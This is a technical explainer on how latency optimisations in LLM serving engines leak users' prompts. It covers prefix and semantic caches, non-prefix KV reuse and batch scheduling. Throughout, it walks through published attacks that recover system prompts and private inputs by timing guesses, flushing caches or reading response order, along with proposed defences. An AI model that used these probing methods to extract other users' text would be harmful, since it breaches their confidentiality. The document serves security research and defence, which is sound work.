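# Speed and confidentiality in LLM serving: how latency optimisations leak information and what it costs to stop them

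## How an LLM service answers a request, and what its timing can reveal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting it piece by piece. Most people use one through a provider, which runs the model on its own graphics processors (GPUs) and serves many customers, or tenants, on the same machines. Customers reach the model through a chat application or through an interface (API) that other software calls. GPUs are expensive and users dislike waiting, so providers avoid repeating work where they can and process several requests at a time to keep the hardware busy. Some of these optimisations make the duration of a response, or the size of the packets that carry it, depend on what a customer wrote. Somebody who can measure either may then learn something about the text without reading it.

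### One request from prompt to answer

vLLM is a widely used open-source serving engine, and Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows a request through it. The server first tokenises the prompt, which means cutting it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replacing each with a number. A router then picks an instance, that is, one complete copy of the model on one or more GPUs. vLLM's own rule scores each instance at four times its waiting requests plus its running ones and takes the lowest score. Other routers, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Simple is Better*, describe, also favour an instance that has already processed the beginning of the same prompt. The request joins the queue of the chosen instance.

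An instance works in steps, each of which is one forward pass of the model over a batch of tokens from one or more requests. A token budget caps how many tokens the scheduler may put into a step. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) took the default budgets of ten engines from their code and documentation. vLLM's default is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, depending on the GPU's memory. A prompt longer than the budget takes more than one step.

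In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. For every prompt token, it also computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs to relate later tokens to that one. The engine keeps these in memory as the KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each pass processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the KV cache. Some providers run the two stages on separate GPUs and send the KV cache between them. In streaming mode, the server sends each token as soon as the model produces it. Otherwise, it sends the whole answer once the last token is ready.

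### Why prefill and decode have different limits

In every step, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. The two can overlap, so the slower one determines how long the step takes. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that fetching the 14 GB of weights at 2,039 GB per second takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 14 billion operations per token, which take 0.045 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 312 trillion per second. A GPU decoding for a single user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

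For all but short prompts, prefill spends more time on arithmetic than on reading the weights, because one reading serves every token of the prompt. At the same peak rates, a 1,000-token prompt still needs about 7 milliseconds for reading the weights, but about 45 milliseconds for arithmetic. The two times are equal at around 150 tokens.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) generalises this by comparing a workload's arithmetic intensity with a chip's ridge point. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the workload performs per byte fetched, and the ridge point is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory limits a workload whose intensity is below the ridge point, and computation limits one above it. The ridge point is about 590 operations per byte for NVIDIA's H100 and about 74 for the H20, which has far less arithmetic power. For a 671-billion-parameter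 model decoding for 64 requests together, Liu calculates an intensity of about 11, well below both ridge points.

Measured times come close to this kind of calculation. Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, timed models on the DGX Spark, a desktop machine. For dense models, which use all their weights on every token, a single decode step took 1.12 to 1.27 times as long as just reading the weights.

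Skipped work can leak information through the timing of different tokens. Skipping part of a prefill makes the first token arrive sooner, while skipping decode passes makes the later tokens arrive faster.

### Four measures of speed

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, break it down as

TTFT = gateway time + queueing time + execution time.

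Gateway time covers routing and the network. Queueing time is the rest of the step in progress when the request arrives, plus any further steps that start before the request gets its turn. Execution time is the total time of the steps that process its prompt. Where prefill and decode run on separate machines, *Crossflow* (2026) also counts the transfer of the KV cache. Execution time depends mainly on how much of the prompt the model still has to compute, and queueing time on the requests other people have sent. A customer can measure only the sum of these times, so queueing on a busy service can obscure a timing signal that is obvious on an idle one.

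Inter-token latency is the time between two successive output tokens. Studies often report its average over a response as "time per output token". Throughput is the number of tokens or requests the system completes per second across all users.

Goodput counts only the requests served within a stated latency target. *DistServe* (2024) defines it as the highest request rate per GPU at which a set share of requests, such as 90%, meets the target. Bhimani and colleagues instead measure it at each load, as the number of requests per second that get their first token within 3 seconds and have an average gap of at most 100 milliseconds between later tokens.

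Throughput and goodput can move in opposite directions. When Bhimani and colleagues served the model Llama-3.1-8B on one machine, a single request received a token every 72 milliseconds, or 13 tokens per second. With 32 requests in flight, the machine produced 131 tokens per second across all requests. With 64 in flight, the typical gap between tokens was 521 milliseconds and no request met the target. Across their benchmark, throughput was highest at 64 requests, the heaviest load they tried, in 43 of 47 combinations of model and machine, but goodput at that load was zero in all 47. A defence that reduces throughput by two per cent may therefore reduce goodput by much more, if the delay it adds pushes responses past the target.

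### How a saving becomes a signal

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache after a request ends, so a later prompt that begins with the same tokens can skip prefill for those tokens. Batching processes several requests in one step, so the weights are read once for all of them. Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them in one pass, which reduces the number of large-model passes when the predictions are right. Streaming doesn't reduce computation, but it lets the user start reading before the answer is finished.

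How each of these behaves depends on what people write. Caching saves time only if somebody has already sent the same opening, and guessing ahead works best on predictable text. Batching makes the speed of one request depend on the others processed with it, and streaming makes the rhythm and size of the answer visible in network traffic. Each can therefore open a side channel, which is a way to learn private information from a by-product of a computation, such as its duration, instead of from its output.

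Operating systems have had a similar leak in how they manage memory. A system that finds identical memory pages in two programs can keep one copy for both to read. If one program later writes to the page, the system must first make it a private copy, so the write takes noticeably longer. An attacker can fill a page with guessed content, wait long enough for a merge, then write to the page and time the write. A slow write means that another page in memory had the same contents.

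Schwarzl, Kraft and colleagues (2021) report in *Remote Memory-Deduplication Attacks* that Windows and Linux disabled memory merging by default after researchers used it to spy on neighbouring virtual machines, and even from JavaScript on a web page. Windows 10 later brought it back, but only within a single security domain, or trust domain, meaning a set of users or requests that are allowed to learn about one another. However, a web server stores strangers' data next to its own inside one domain. By sending web requests and timing the replies, without running any code of their own on the server, Schwarzl and colleagues transmitted up to 34 bytes per hour over the internet and extracted database records at 1.5 bytes per hour on a local network.

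A match in an LLM cache has the opposite effect and makes the response faster. The attack still works by guessing and timing, and it is still difficult to decide who may share with whom.

### Two observers and two questions

A co-tenant attacker is an ordinary customer who times their own requests to learn about other customers. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao assume this attacker has a few accounts and stays within the provider's rate limits. The attacker chooses what to send and when, and sees what the service returns for those requests: the arrival time and content of each token, the token counts, error codes and the bill. The attacker cannot see or control other customers' traffic. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that the attacker does not always need an account with the provider. Many applications forward all their users' requests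 to a provider under one key, so signing up for the application can be enough.

A network observer, such as the operator of a wireless network, sits on the path between a victim and the service. The observer can see the size and timing of the victim's encrypted packets but cannot read them, and does not need to hold an account or send anything. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Beyond Data Privacy* that victims are often unaware of such passive collection.

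The co-tenant attacker can test whether someone recently used a particular text, but usually cannot tell who. The network observer knows whose connection it is, but has to infer the text from the size and timing of the packets. A provider needs a separate defence against each, because barring customers from sharing a cache does not change the packets, and padding the packets does not hide from a customer how quickly their own request came back.

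Either observer may want to learn one of two things. The first is membership, which means whether a given text was used. The co-tenant attacker tests this with a probe, a request sent to find out whether a guessed text is in the cache. A match can matter even if the text is not secret. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao give the example of a public document. A match shows that some request used the document, and when, which is enough to monitor a person's activity or estimate how widely an application is used.

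Reconstruction means working out what an unknown text says, which is harder than testing for membership. An attacker can do it by repeating membership tests and extending each guess that matches. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who finds that "John" matches and then tries "John Doe". The feasibility of this depends heavily on how guessable the text is. Pennas and colleagues used software to find personal details in four collections of real prompts, then had a small language model guess them from the surrounding words. It succeeded for between 23% and 52.5% of the prompts with such details, depending on the collection. The test did not involve timing, so these figures indicate how good an attacker's guesses might be, not how often an attack succeeds. Reconstruction also requires the victim's text to stay in the cache through many probes, rather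 than the single probe needed to test membership.

### How studies score an attack

An attacker's advantage is the probability that they answer "cached" when a text is cached minus the probability that they answer "cached" when it is not. If an attacker tests 100 cached texts and 100 uncached ones, and answers "cached" for 90 of the first group and 15 of the second, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always answering correctly gives 1. The measure comes from research on inferring whether a model's training data included a given record. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalised it, and the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) writes it as recall minus false-positive rate.

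With caches, the advantage from a single probe is what matters. Sun and Xiao explain in *Isonomy* that the first probe puts the text into the cache, so later probes find it there whether or not it was there before.

Attack success rate, in this setting, is the share of all answers that are correct. If half the texts are cached, it equals (1 + advantage) / 2, here 87.5%. With any other mixture it can mislead badly, as the same attacker's results show when only one text in 100 is cached:

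| | Half of the texts cached | One text in 100 cached |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Attack success rate | 87.5% | 85% |
| Success rate of always answering "not cached" | 50% | 99% |
| Share of "cached" answers that are right | 86% | 6% |

The conversion is useful for comparing studies. Song and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy from a single trial against a cache that reuses answers to similar questions. If hits and misses were equally common in that test, the advantage was about 0.63.

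AUC (area under the curve) measures how well an attack's score, such as a response time, separates cached texts from uncached ones before anyone has chosen a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cached text appears more likely to be cached than a randomly chosen uncached one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not 0, so an AUC of 0.55 is a weak result even though an advantage of 0.55 is a serious leak.

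*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) warns that AUC does not fully capture the risk at low false-positive rates, and the same is true of advantage. One attack might recognise a tenth of cached texts with certainty and learn nothing about the rest, while another answers "cached" for 55% of cached texts and 45% of uncached ones. Both have an advantage of 0.1 and an AUC of 0.55. But the first attacker can act on every positive answer, whereas the second gets so many false positives that hardly any answer can be acted on. A study that reports only advantage or AUC therefore omits the false-positive rate, which would matter most to an attacker searching for a rare text.

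Sun and Xiao prove in *Where the Savings Go* that a low advantage limits reconstruction for services that read content only through cache lookups. Suppose the candidate texts have equal length and differ in one segment, which is aligned with the blocks in which the cache stores text. If the advantage from one probe is at most ε, and the most likely candidate has probability p before the probe, the attacker identifies the right one with probability at most p + (1 − p) × 2ε. With 100 equally likely candidates and ε = 0.01, the chance rises from 1% to at most just under 3%. If the candidates differ in d segments, 2ε becomes 2dε, so the bound loosens as the unknown part grows.

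## Caches: why reused text comes back faster

Prefix caching is useful because many prompts begin with text that the server has processed before. A chatbot places the same instructions before every question, and each new request in a conversation includes the earlier turns. A request is a cache hit if the cache already holds the computation for part of its prompt, and a cache miss otherwise.

### Why reuse has to start at the first token

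An LLM processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to set how much weight each one gets, adds up their values using those weights, and passes the result to the next layer. LLMs that generate text use causal attention, which means a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

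Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so a server can reuse them whatever comes next. Earlier text, however, does affect the keys and values of later tokens. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, but from the second layer on they also depend on the preceding tokens, because the first layer has mixed in information from them. The prompts "Anna has diabetes" and "Peter has diabetes" end in the same two words, but the keys and values of those words differ. Two requests can therefore share stored tensors only for a prefix that is identical from the first token, as Yan and Zhang explain in *Mirage* (2026). If two prompts start with different users' names, the server cannot reuse anything that follows the names.

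### How an engine finds the match

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a label, which Sun and Xiao describe in *Where the Savings Go*. The label is a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice differs for different inputs:

label of block i = hash(label of block i − 1, tokens of block i).

Each label depends on the one before it, so two blocks have the same label only if all the text up to the end of the block is the same. When a request arrives, vLLM looks up its labels in order until one is missing, reuses the blocks it has found and computes the rest. If two prompts have only their first 40 tokens in common, they share two full blocks, or 32 tokens. The other eight belong to a block whose remaining tokens differ, so vLLM computes them again.

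SGLang, another open-source engine, keeps the keys and values of both prompts and generated answers in a radix tree (*SGLang*, 2023). Each edge of the tree holds a run of tokens with their keys and values, and requests that begin with the same text share a path from the root until they diverge (*Context Language Models*, 2026). SGLang follows the tree for as long as a new request's tokens match, then prefills the rest.

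The unit of matching makes a large difference to an attacker. In SGLang, each additional correct token extends the match, whereas in vLLM the attacker must get a whole block right to extend it. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives block sizes of 64 tokens for DeepSeek's service and 128 for OpenAI's. The attacker also has limited time, because engines discard old entries when memory runs short. According to Sun and Xiao, providers describe retention periods of about five minutes to 24 hours.

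### The arithmetic of a hit

A cache hit of 1,024 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, lets an NVIDIA L40S GPU skip about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16.4 trillion in total. At the chip's peak of 362 trillion operations per second, those operations would take 45 milliseconds.

With the cache, the GPU only has to read stored numbers. The model has 32 layers, and in each layer it stores eight key vectors and eight value vectors per token. Each vector has 128 numbers of two bytes, so the total is

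32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 128 KiB per token,

or 128 MiB for the whole prefix. At the L40S's memory bandwidth of 864 GB per second, reading this takes 0.16 milliseconds, nearly 300 times less than computing it. Song and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for one token on an older 7-billion-parameter model and an A100, and got 0.045 milliseconds for computing against 0.35 microseconds for reading. Their ratio is smaller, about 130, mainly because the older model stores four times as much per token.

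Sun and Xiao measured the saving on an idle L40S. They sent a request with a 1,024-token cached prefix, followed by 16 short requests, and each of the 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than when the prefix was not cached. This is about one and a half times the calculated figure, which implies that the chip ran at about two-thirds of its peak rate. That is plausible because GPUs rarely reach their peak.

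The cached request's own TTFT can fall by less than this. The GPU still has to read 16 GB of weights even if little of the prompt remains to be computed, and that takes about 19 milliseconds on an L40S. The arithmetic takes longer than that only above roughly 420 tokens. If a 210-token prompt has a step to itself, finding 200 of its tokens in the cache saves almost no time, because the step takes about 19 milliseconds either way. In Sun and Xiao's test, the short requests filled the steps, so every skipped token shortened the wait. When they tried a hit of 16 tokens, the cached request's own TTFT gave an advantage of only 0.07.

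For requests that miss the cache completely, Yan and Zhang model the delay as

TTFT ≈ a + bL,

where L is the length of the prompt in tokens, a covers fixed costs such as tokenising and scheduling, and b is the extra time per token. If the first h tokens are in the cache, the server computes only L − h of them, so a hit is faster by about bh. Sun and Xiao's measurement gives a b of about 0.067 milliseconds, so a hit of 256 tokens would save 17 milliseconds and one of 4,096 tokens about 270. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested commercial services in August 2024 with prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens. TTFT rose almost linearly with length for misses but stayed flat for hits, and the gap was typically several hundred milliseconds.

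The straight line is least accurate for very short and very long prompts. Even a short prompt takes at least as long as reading the weights. In a long prompt, each token takes more computation than the last because it attends to more predecessors. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adds about 2% to the arithmetic for 1,024 tokens but more than a quarter for 16,384, so a long cache hit saves more time than the line predicts.

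### What strengthens or weakens the signal

Pennas and colleagues compared the TTFT of cache hits and misses for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how hard hits and misses are to tell apart by calculating the overlap between their TTFT distributions, which is 0 if the distributions have no times in common and 1 if they are identical. The best possible advantage an attacker can gain from one measurement is one minus the overlap.

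At one request per second, the gap grew with the length of the shared prefix, and it became visible at shorter lengths in larger models. Both results fit the formula, in which a longer match increases h and a larger model increases b. The smallest model, LLaVA-0.5B, computed the prefix so quickly that hits and misses were practically indistinguishable. A faster GPU reduces b, so Llama-2-7B had a much smaller gap on an H100 than on the older A100. But providers also use new hardware to run larger models with longer prompts, so it won't necessarily solve the problem.

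Load changes the noise in response times more than the gap between hits and misses. Pennas and colleagues increased the request rate on a 13-billion-parameter model, with prefixes of up to 500 tokens, until queueing made hits look as slow as misses. Sun and Xiao replayed traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud at a quarter and at half of a server's capacity. In one run, the median TTFT of a 1,024-token hit was only 1 to 16 milliseconds below that of a miss, while response times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. Over all runs at these loads, the advantage from TTFT was between −0.03 and 0.19 for 1,024-token texts, and between 0.79 and 0.97 for 4,096-token texts. Load therefore hides short matches first, and an attacker can wait for a quiet period. Caching still saves time under load, because the requests queued behind a hit start earlier.

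In May 2025, the vLLM project acknowledged the leak as a security flaw, CVE-2025-46570. *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the test behind it. The testers ran a compressed version of Llama-2-70B on an A100 and set vLLM's block size to two tokens. The AUC for distinguishing cache hits from misses was 0.571 when one token matched and 0.99 when eight did, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The entry says even the lower value is enough to "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses, which overstates a result so close to 0.5.

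The value for eight tokens is far more serious. A standard vLLM block is 16 tokens long, so eight tokens alone would not produce a match there, but the smallest possible match would save more time. Sun and Xiao's model was about a ninth of the size, which may explain why their value of 0.07 for 16 tokens looks inconsistent with this result. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists all vLLM versions before 0.9.0 as affected. The fix was a cache salt, a value mixed into the block labels so that only requests with the same salt can share cached text.

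### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

An attacker who knows how a victim's prompt begins can recover the rest by guessing what comes next and building on each correct guess. A correct guess matches more of the cached text than the known words alone, so the response comes sooner than it does after a wrong guess.

This works because the guesses for each token add up instead of multiplying. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens, but testing every option at each of ten positions takes at most a million guesses. A language model that ranks the likely continuations can reduce this to a handful of guesses per token. Yan and Zhang prove that an attacker who learns at most C bits from each probe needs at least H/C probes to identify a secret with H bits of uncertainty. A "hit" or "miss" result carries at most one bit, but a response time precise enough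 to show how long the match was can carry more.

In 2024, Song and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer puts before every conversation, in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. The chatbot ran on SGLang with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a smaller Llama model on other system prompts to suggest the next token, then timed each suggestion alongside a request that was certain to miss the cache. Comparing the two times cancels out most of the drift in the server's speed. With one comparison, they recognised 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. With a majority vote over ten comparisons, the rates were 99% and 0.3%.

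The complete attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy, but it recovered few prompts in full. Each recovered token took an average of 5.57 guesses, with ten pairs of requests per guess, or 111.46 queries in total. Song and colleagues gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses. Of the 200 prompts they attacked, the 100 best results averaged 11.58 recovered tokens, and the longest had 81. They attribute the short recoveries mostly to the model that suggested the tokens, not to the timing.

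The attacker could repeat a measurement because they could get the secret system prompt loaded into the cache again. Each test left the attacker's own text in the cache, so they cleared the cache with unrelated requests before measuring again. The next message to the chatbot then reloaded the system prompt. An attacker can't reload a private message that another user sent only once, so the accuracy of the majority vote does not carry over to that case.

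Song and colleagues also simulated a server that shares text only in larger units. When the minimum rose from one token to four, the attacker recovered 49.0% of tokens, down from 91.5%, and needed an average of 471 queries per token, up from 215. The timing became easier to interpret, but the attacker had to predict four tokens correctly at once.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with vLLM's 16-token blocks by choosing a target with a known structure. Their example was a medical service that inserts six form fields, including age, disease history and symptoms, into a fixed prompt. An attacker who knows the template can guess one field at a time and use each answer to narrow down the next, since age and sex affect which diseases are likely. For a prompt of n tokens with k cached, they modelled the prefill time as proportional to (n − k) × n. With 800-token prompts, this let them correctly infer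 the number of matching blocks in 86% of cases and the number of matching fields in 97%.

They then limited the attacker to five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and 250,000 tokens of cache. The headline results, 62% of disease entries and 12.5% of complete forms, come from two different guessing methods. The method that found 62% of disease entries recovered 9.5% of complete forms. A baseline that guessed at random from values in the training data recovered 45.5% of disease entries and 8% of complete forms, so much of the success came from knowing what patients usually write. Some of the test forms came from the same collection of patient conversations as the training data, which helped the attacker. Without the limits, the best method recovered 49% of complete forms, at an average of about 500,000 attempts each.

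In 2026, Yan and Zhang re-ran both attacks on SGLang with no defence in place. In Early Bird, the attacker had to identify the first token of a hidden name or other private detail from 467 candidates. In InputSnatch, the attacker had to identify a combination of a name and a medical condition, with 500 options for each. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | Early Bird, up to 100 guesses | Early Bird, up to 1,000 guesses | InputSnatch |
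|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2% | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 21.6% | 92.4% | 59.4% |

The Early Bird test allows 1,000 guesses, enough to try every candidate, so the range from 6.2% to 92.4% reflects how well an attacker can identify the right one from timing. Success rose with model size, which agrees with Pennas and colleagues' measurements. The 92.4% isn't comparable with the original 89.0%, because finding one token in a fixed list is a different task from continuing an unknown text. An attack that uses the order in which responses arrive, instead of how long they take, succeeded 67.6% to 81.8% of the time and did not depend on model size in this way.

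### Caches that match meaning

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions. GPTCache, a widely used open-source example, converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the application returns the stored answer without querying the model. Otherwise it queries the model and saves the new answer. Zheng and colleagues cite research that found up to 31% of LLM calls to be redundant, so the saving can be considerable.

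A hit in a prefix cache skips only part of prefill, but a hit in a semantic cache skips both prefill and decoding, so the timing gap between hits and misses is much easier to see. Yan and Zhang measured a mean gap of about 70 milliseconds with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and about 450 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter model, and the AUC was at least 0.99 in every test. Zheng and colleagues told hits from misses with 100% accuracy. The attacker still has to ask a question close enough to the victim's and interpret a hit correctly, since a merely similar question could have produced it.

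Song and colleagues studied this with requests such as one for a meeting agenda about a named patient with a given condition. The victim could phrase the request in different ways, and the attacker tried to find out whether a particular name and condition had appeared together. False positives depended on how similar the other requests were:

| Victim's request | Attacker reports a match, one attempt | Attacker reports a match, five attempts |
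|---|---|---|
| Same name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Same name, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Different name, same condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The 81.4% that Song and colleagues report as accuracy is the detection rate for true matches. Subtracting their average false-positive rate of 4.5% gives a single attempt an advantage of about 0.77. Treating 81.4% as the share of all answers that were correct would give 0.63 instead. The advantage falls to 0.70 if the only alternative is that the same person has a different condition, which may be the distinction an attacker wants to make.

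Searching for an unknown question is harder than checking a suspicion. Yan and Zhang's attacker identified the right medical topic 96% to 99% of the time when choosing among ten, but only 54% to 62% when choosing among all 40 in the collection, where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues searched for legal questions in 13 areas of law, using a stricter similarity threshold than GPTCache's default. They counted a search as successful if it found a question similar enough to trigger the stored answer, so the attacker learns the subject of somebody's legal problem but not the wording. Success rates ranged from 43% for infringement cases to 100% for traffic accidents, property disputes, and demolition and resettlement.

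As a defence, Song and colleagues propose anonymising questions before the cache compares them. Their prototype uses Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal details, to replace names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items with placeholders, then restores the originals in the answer shown to the user. Anonymising also lets more users share answers, because questions that differ only in a name become identical. In a test with 1,000 sentences, it added about 6 milliseconds, or about 4%, to a cache hit that otherwise took 140 milliseconds.

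The test measured the delay but did not measure how well the attack works afterwards. The list of details to remove does not include medical conditions, so an attacker could probably still find out that someone had asked about a rare disease. Hiding the name is still useful because a co-tenant attacker usually has no other way to tell who asked. The protection depends on the tool recognising every name.

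### Caches that reuse fragments anywhere in a prompt

Prefix caching is of little use to applications that retrieve documents and add them to a prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), because many users may need the same document but have different text before it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, show that this variation also hides the document from the attacks described so far. With a 300-token probe on Llama-2-7B, correctly guessing the document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the text before it also matched. When that text was wrong, the difference was 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from noise.

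Systems such as LMCache and CacheBlend get around the restriction by storing documents in blocks of, for example, 256 tokens and inserting them wherever they are needed. The stored keys and values are then slightly wrong, because they were computed without the new text that precedes them and may now be in a different position. The engine corrects them by recomputing some of the tokens. It also computes any tokens at the end that do not fill a block.

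This makes the document detectable again. In prompts of 16,000 tokens, Sun and colleagues measured an average time to first token of 7,656 milliseconds when the document was in the cache and 8,120 when it wasn't. The 464-millisecond gap is large in absolute terms but only 6% of the total. With 30 measurements, it was statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.025).

TTFT also rose in steps, by 38.6 milliseconds for each full block and 0.13 milliseconds for each leftover token. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker can use this to estimate the length of a victim's hidden text to within about 30 tokens. At 0.13 milliseconds per token, computing 256 tokens from scratch would take only about 33 milliseconds, so it is unclear how much time reusing a block saved in that test.

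Their attack, SpliceLeak, then recovers the private text in front of a shared document, working backwards from the token directly before it. By their account, the engine checks how much the stored keys and values differ from those the new text requires, and recomputes less if the attacker's token matches the victim's. In 65 tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with ten hidden tokens, correct guesses came back a median of 104 milliseconds faster and the attack recovered every token. It used 63 requests per token, three for each of 21 candidates.

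Sun and colleagues always included the correct token among the 21 candidates, so the 100% success rate measures only how well timing identifies it. They expect that an attacker would need 100 or more candidates per token for freely written text. It is also hard to see why matching one neighbouring token, with filler in front of it, should reduce the recomputation so much, because a document's keys and values depend on all the text before it. In a separate test with a known template, the right medical condition cut the delay from 1,155 to 98 milliseconds. This seems to be an ordinary prefix-cache hit, because they say the wrong guesses broke an exact prefix match.

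Sun and colleagues propose two changes to the engine. The first always recomputes the boundary block as if the guess had been wrong. This removed the 104-millisecond gap, but correct guesses then came back a median of 9 milliseconds later than wrong ones. They count this as success, though a consistent difference in the other direction can also identify the right token if the noise is low enough. The second change pads the private text to a full block to hide its length. They report that this adds less than 5 milliseconds, but that figure is for 16-token blocks, which need an average of 7.5 tokens of padding. The 256-token blocks in their attack would need an average of about 128, which would add 17 milliseconds at the rate they measured.

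## Batching and scheduling: how one request affects the timing of others

In the cache attacks described so far, the attacker times the response to their own guess. But requests on a shared GPU run together and wait in one queue, so a cache hit also changes when the server processes other requests. An attacker can therefore detect a hit from the order in which several responses arrive, or from the timing of requests that share no text with the cached prompt.

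### How continuous batching works

With static batching, a server runs a group of requests together and starts the next group only when the longest answer is finished, so a long answer can delay a short one. With continuous batching, the scheduler chooses which requests to run at each step. A request leaves the batch as soon as its answer is finished, and a waiting request takes its place.

Sun and Xiao's *Where the Savings Go* describes how vLLM fills a step. The scheduler starts with requests that are already running. A request in decode takes one token of the step's budget, and a prompt left unfinished in the previous step takes as many tokens as it still needs. The scheduler gives the rest of the budget to waiting requests in order of arrival. If the last request's prompt doesn't fit, the scheduler splits it and continues with it in the next step.

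Running requests together increases throughput because the server reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, and reading them takes up most of a decode step. A step for 32 users therefore takes only slightly longer than a step for one, apart from the time needed to read their KV caches.

The token budget limits how long a step can last. A full step of 2,048 tokens took about 156 milliseconds on Sun and Xiao's L40S, so a user in the middle of an answer waits roughly that long for the next token when the step also carries prefill. Without the budget, a 16,000-token prompt would delay that token by more than a second. A larger budget spreads each step's fixed overhead over more tokens but lengthens the pauses.

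First-come-first-served admission doesn't increase throughput by itself, but it stops newer requests from overtaking a long prompt indefinitely. Splitting prompts at the edge of the budget keeps the steps full. The scheduler is also work-conserving, meaning it never leaves the GPU idle while work is waiting, so any time saved on one request goes to the next. All ten engines that Sun and Xiao examined schedule in steps and admit requests in order of arrival by default, though some, including SGLang, put prefill and decode in separate steps.

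Continuous batching protects users from one another quite well in one respect. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, flooded a vLLM server with requests designed to produce extremely long answers. Even when these made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, TTFT for normal users rose by only about 3% to 5.7%. They prove that, on a stable server with enough memory, one such request delays another user's first token by an average of at most

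prefill time of the long request / number of batch slots,

however long its answer is. The protection ends when the KV cache fills the memory, because a waiting request that doesn't fit then blocks everything behind it.

This bound is an average over requests that arrive at different times. A request already queued directly behind a long prefill must wait for all of it, and an attacker can choose that position.

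### Serving cache hits first reveals them through response order

SGLang can schedule requests by longest prefix match instead of arrival order. It sorts waiting requests by how much of their prompt is already cached and serves the longest match first, so that requests use a stored prefix before the engine discards it. Longest prefix match was SGLang's default when Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used it to recover other users' prompts in an attack they named PromptPeek.

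Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker already knows the first three words. The attacker queues several guesses for the next word, surrounded by filler requests that keep the server busy. The guess "an" matches one more token of the victim's prompt than "a" or "the", so the scheduler moves it ahead of them and its response arrives earlier. The attacker needs only the order of the responses, not the number of milliseconds the match saved. This is probably why the order-based attack in Yan and Zhang's comparison did not depend on model size in the way the timing attacks did.

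Wu and colleagues ran PromptPeek against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100 while a single user sent prompts. The attacker used a copy of the same model to suggest likely words. The table shows the share of prompts recovered in full and the average number of guesses per token, first for an attacker with no prior knowledge and then for one who knew the template and had to recover only the user's input.

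| Prompts | No prior knowledge | Template known |
|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace | 31%, 212 guesses | 94%, 132 guesses |
| 153 role-play prompts | 78%, 126 guesses | 99%, 68 guesses |
| 1,000 instructions | 90%, 172 guesses | 99.7%, 50 guesses |

The reported 95% success rate for an attacker with no prior knowledge includes prompts recovered only in part. The reported request counts also leave out the filler requests. The method needs more fillers than the server's maximum batch size (16 in these tests) both before and after each group of guesses. The tests sent one guess at a time, so each guess would have required at least 34 additional requests.

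A few difficult words account for most of the guesses. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses each, but "Frank", the start of "Frankish" in a question about European history, took 4,093 without prior knowledge and 24 with it. An attacker who knows a prompt's template can recover private details with few guesses. In a prompt that asked for a diet and exercise plan, 60 guesses were enough to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height.

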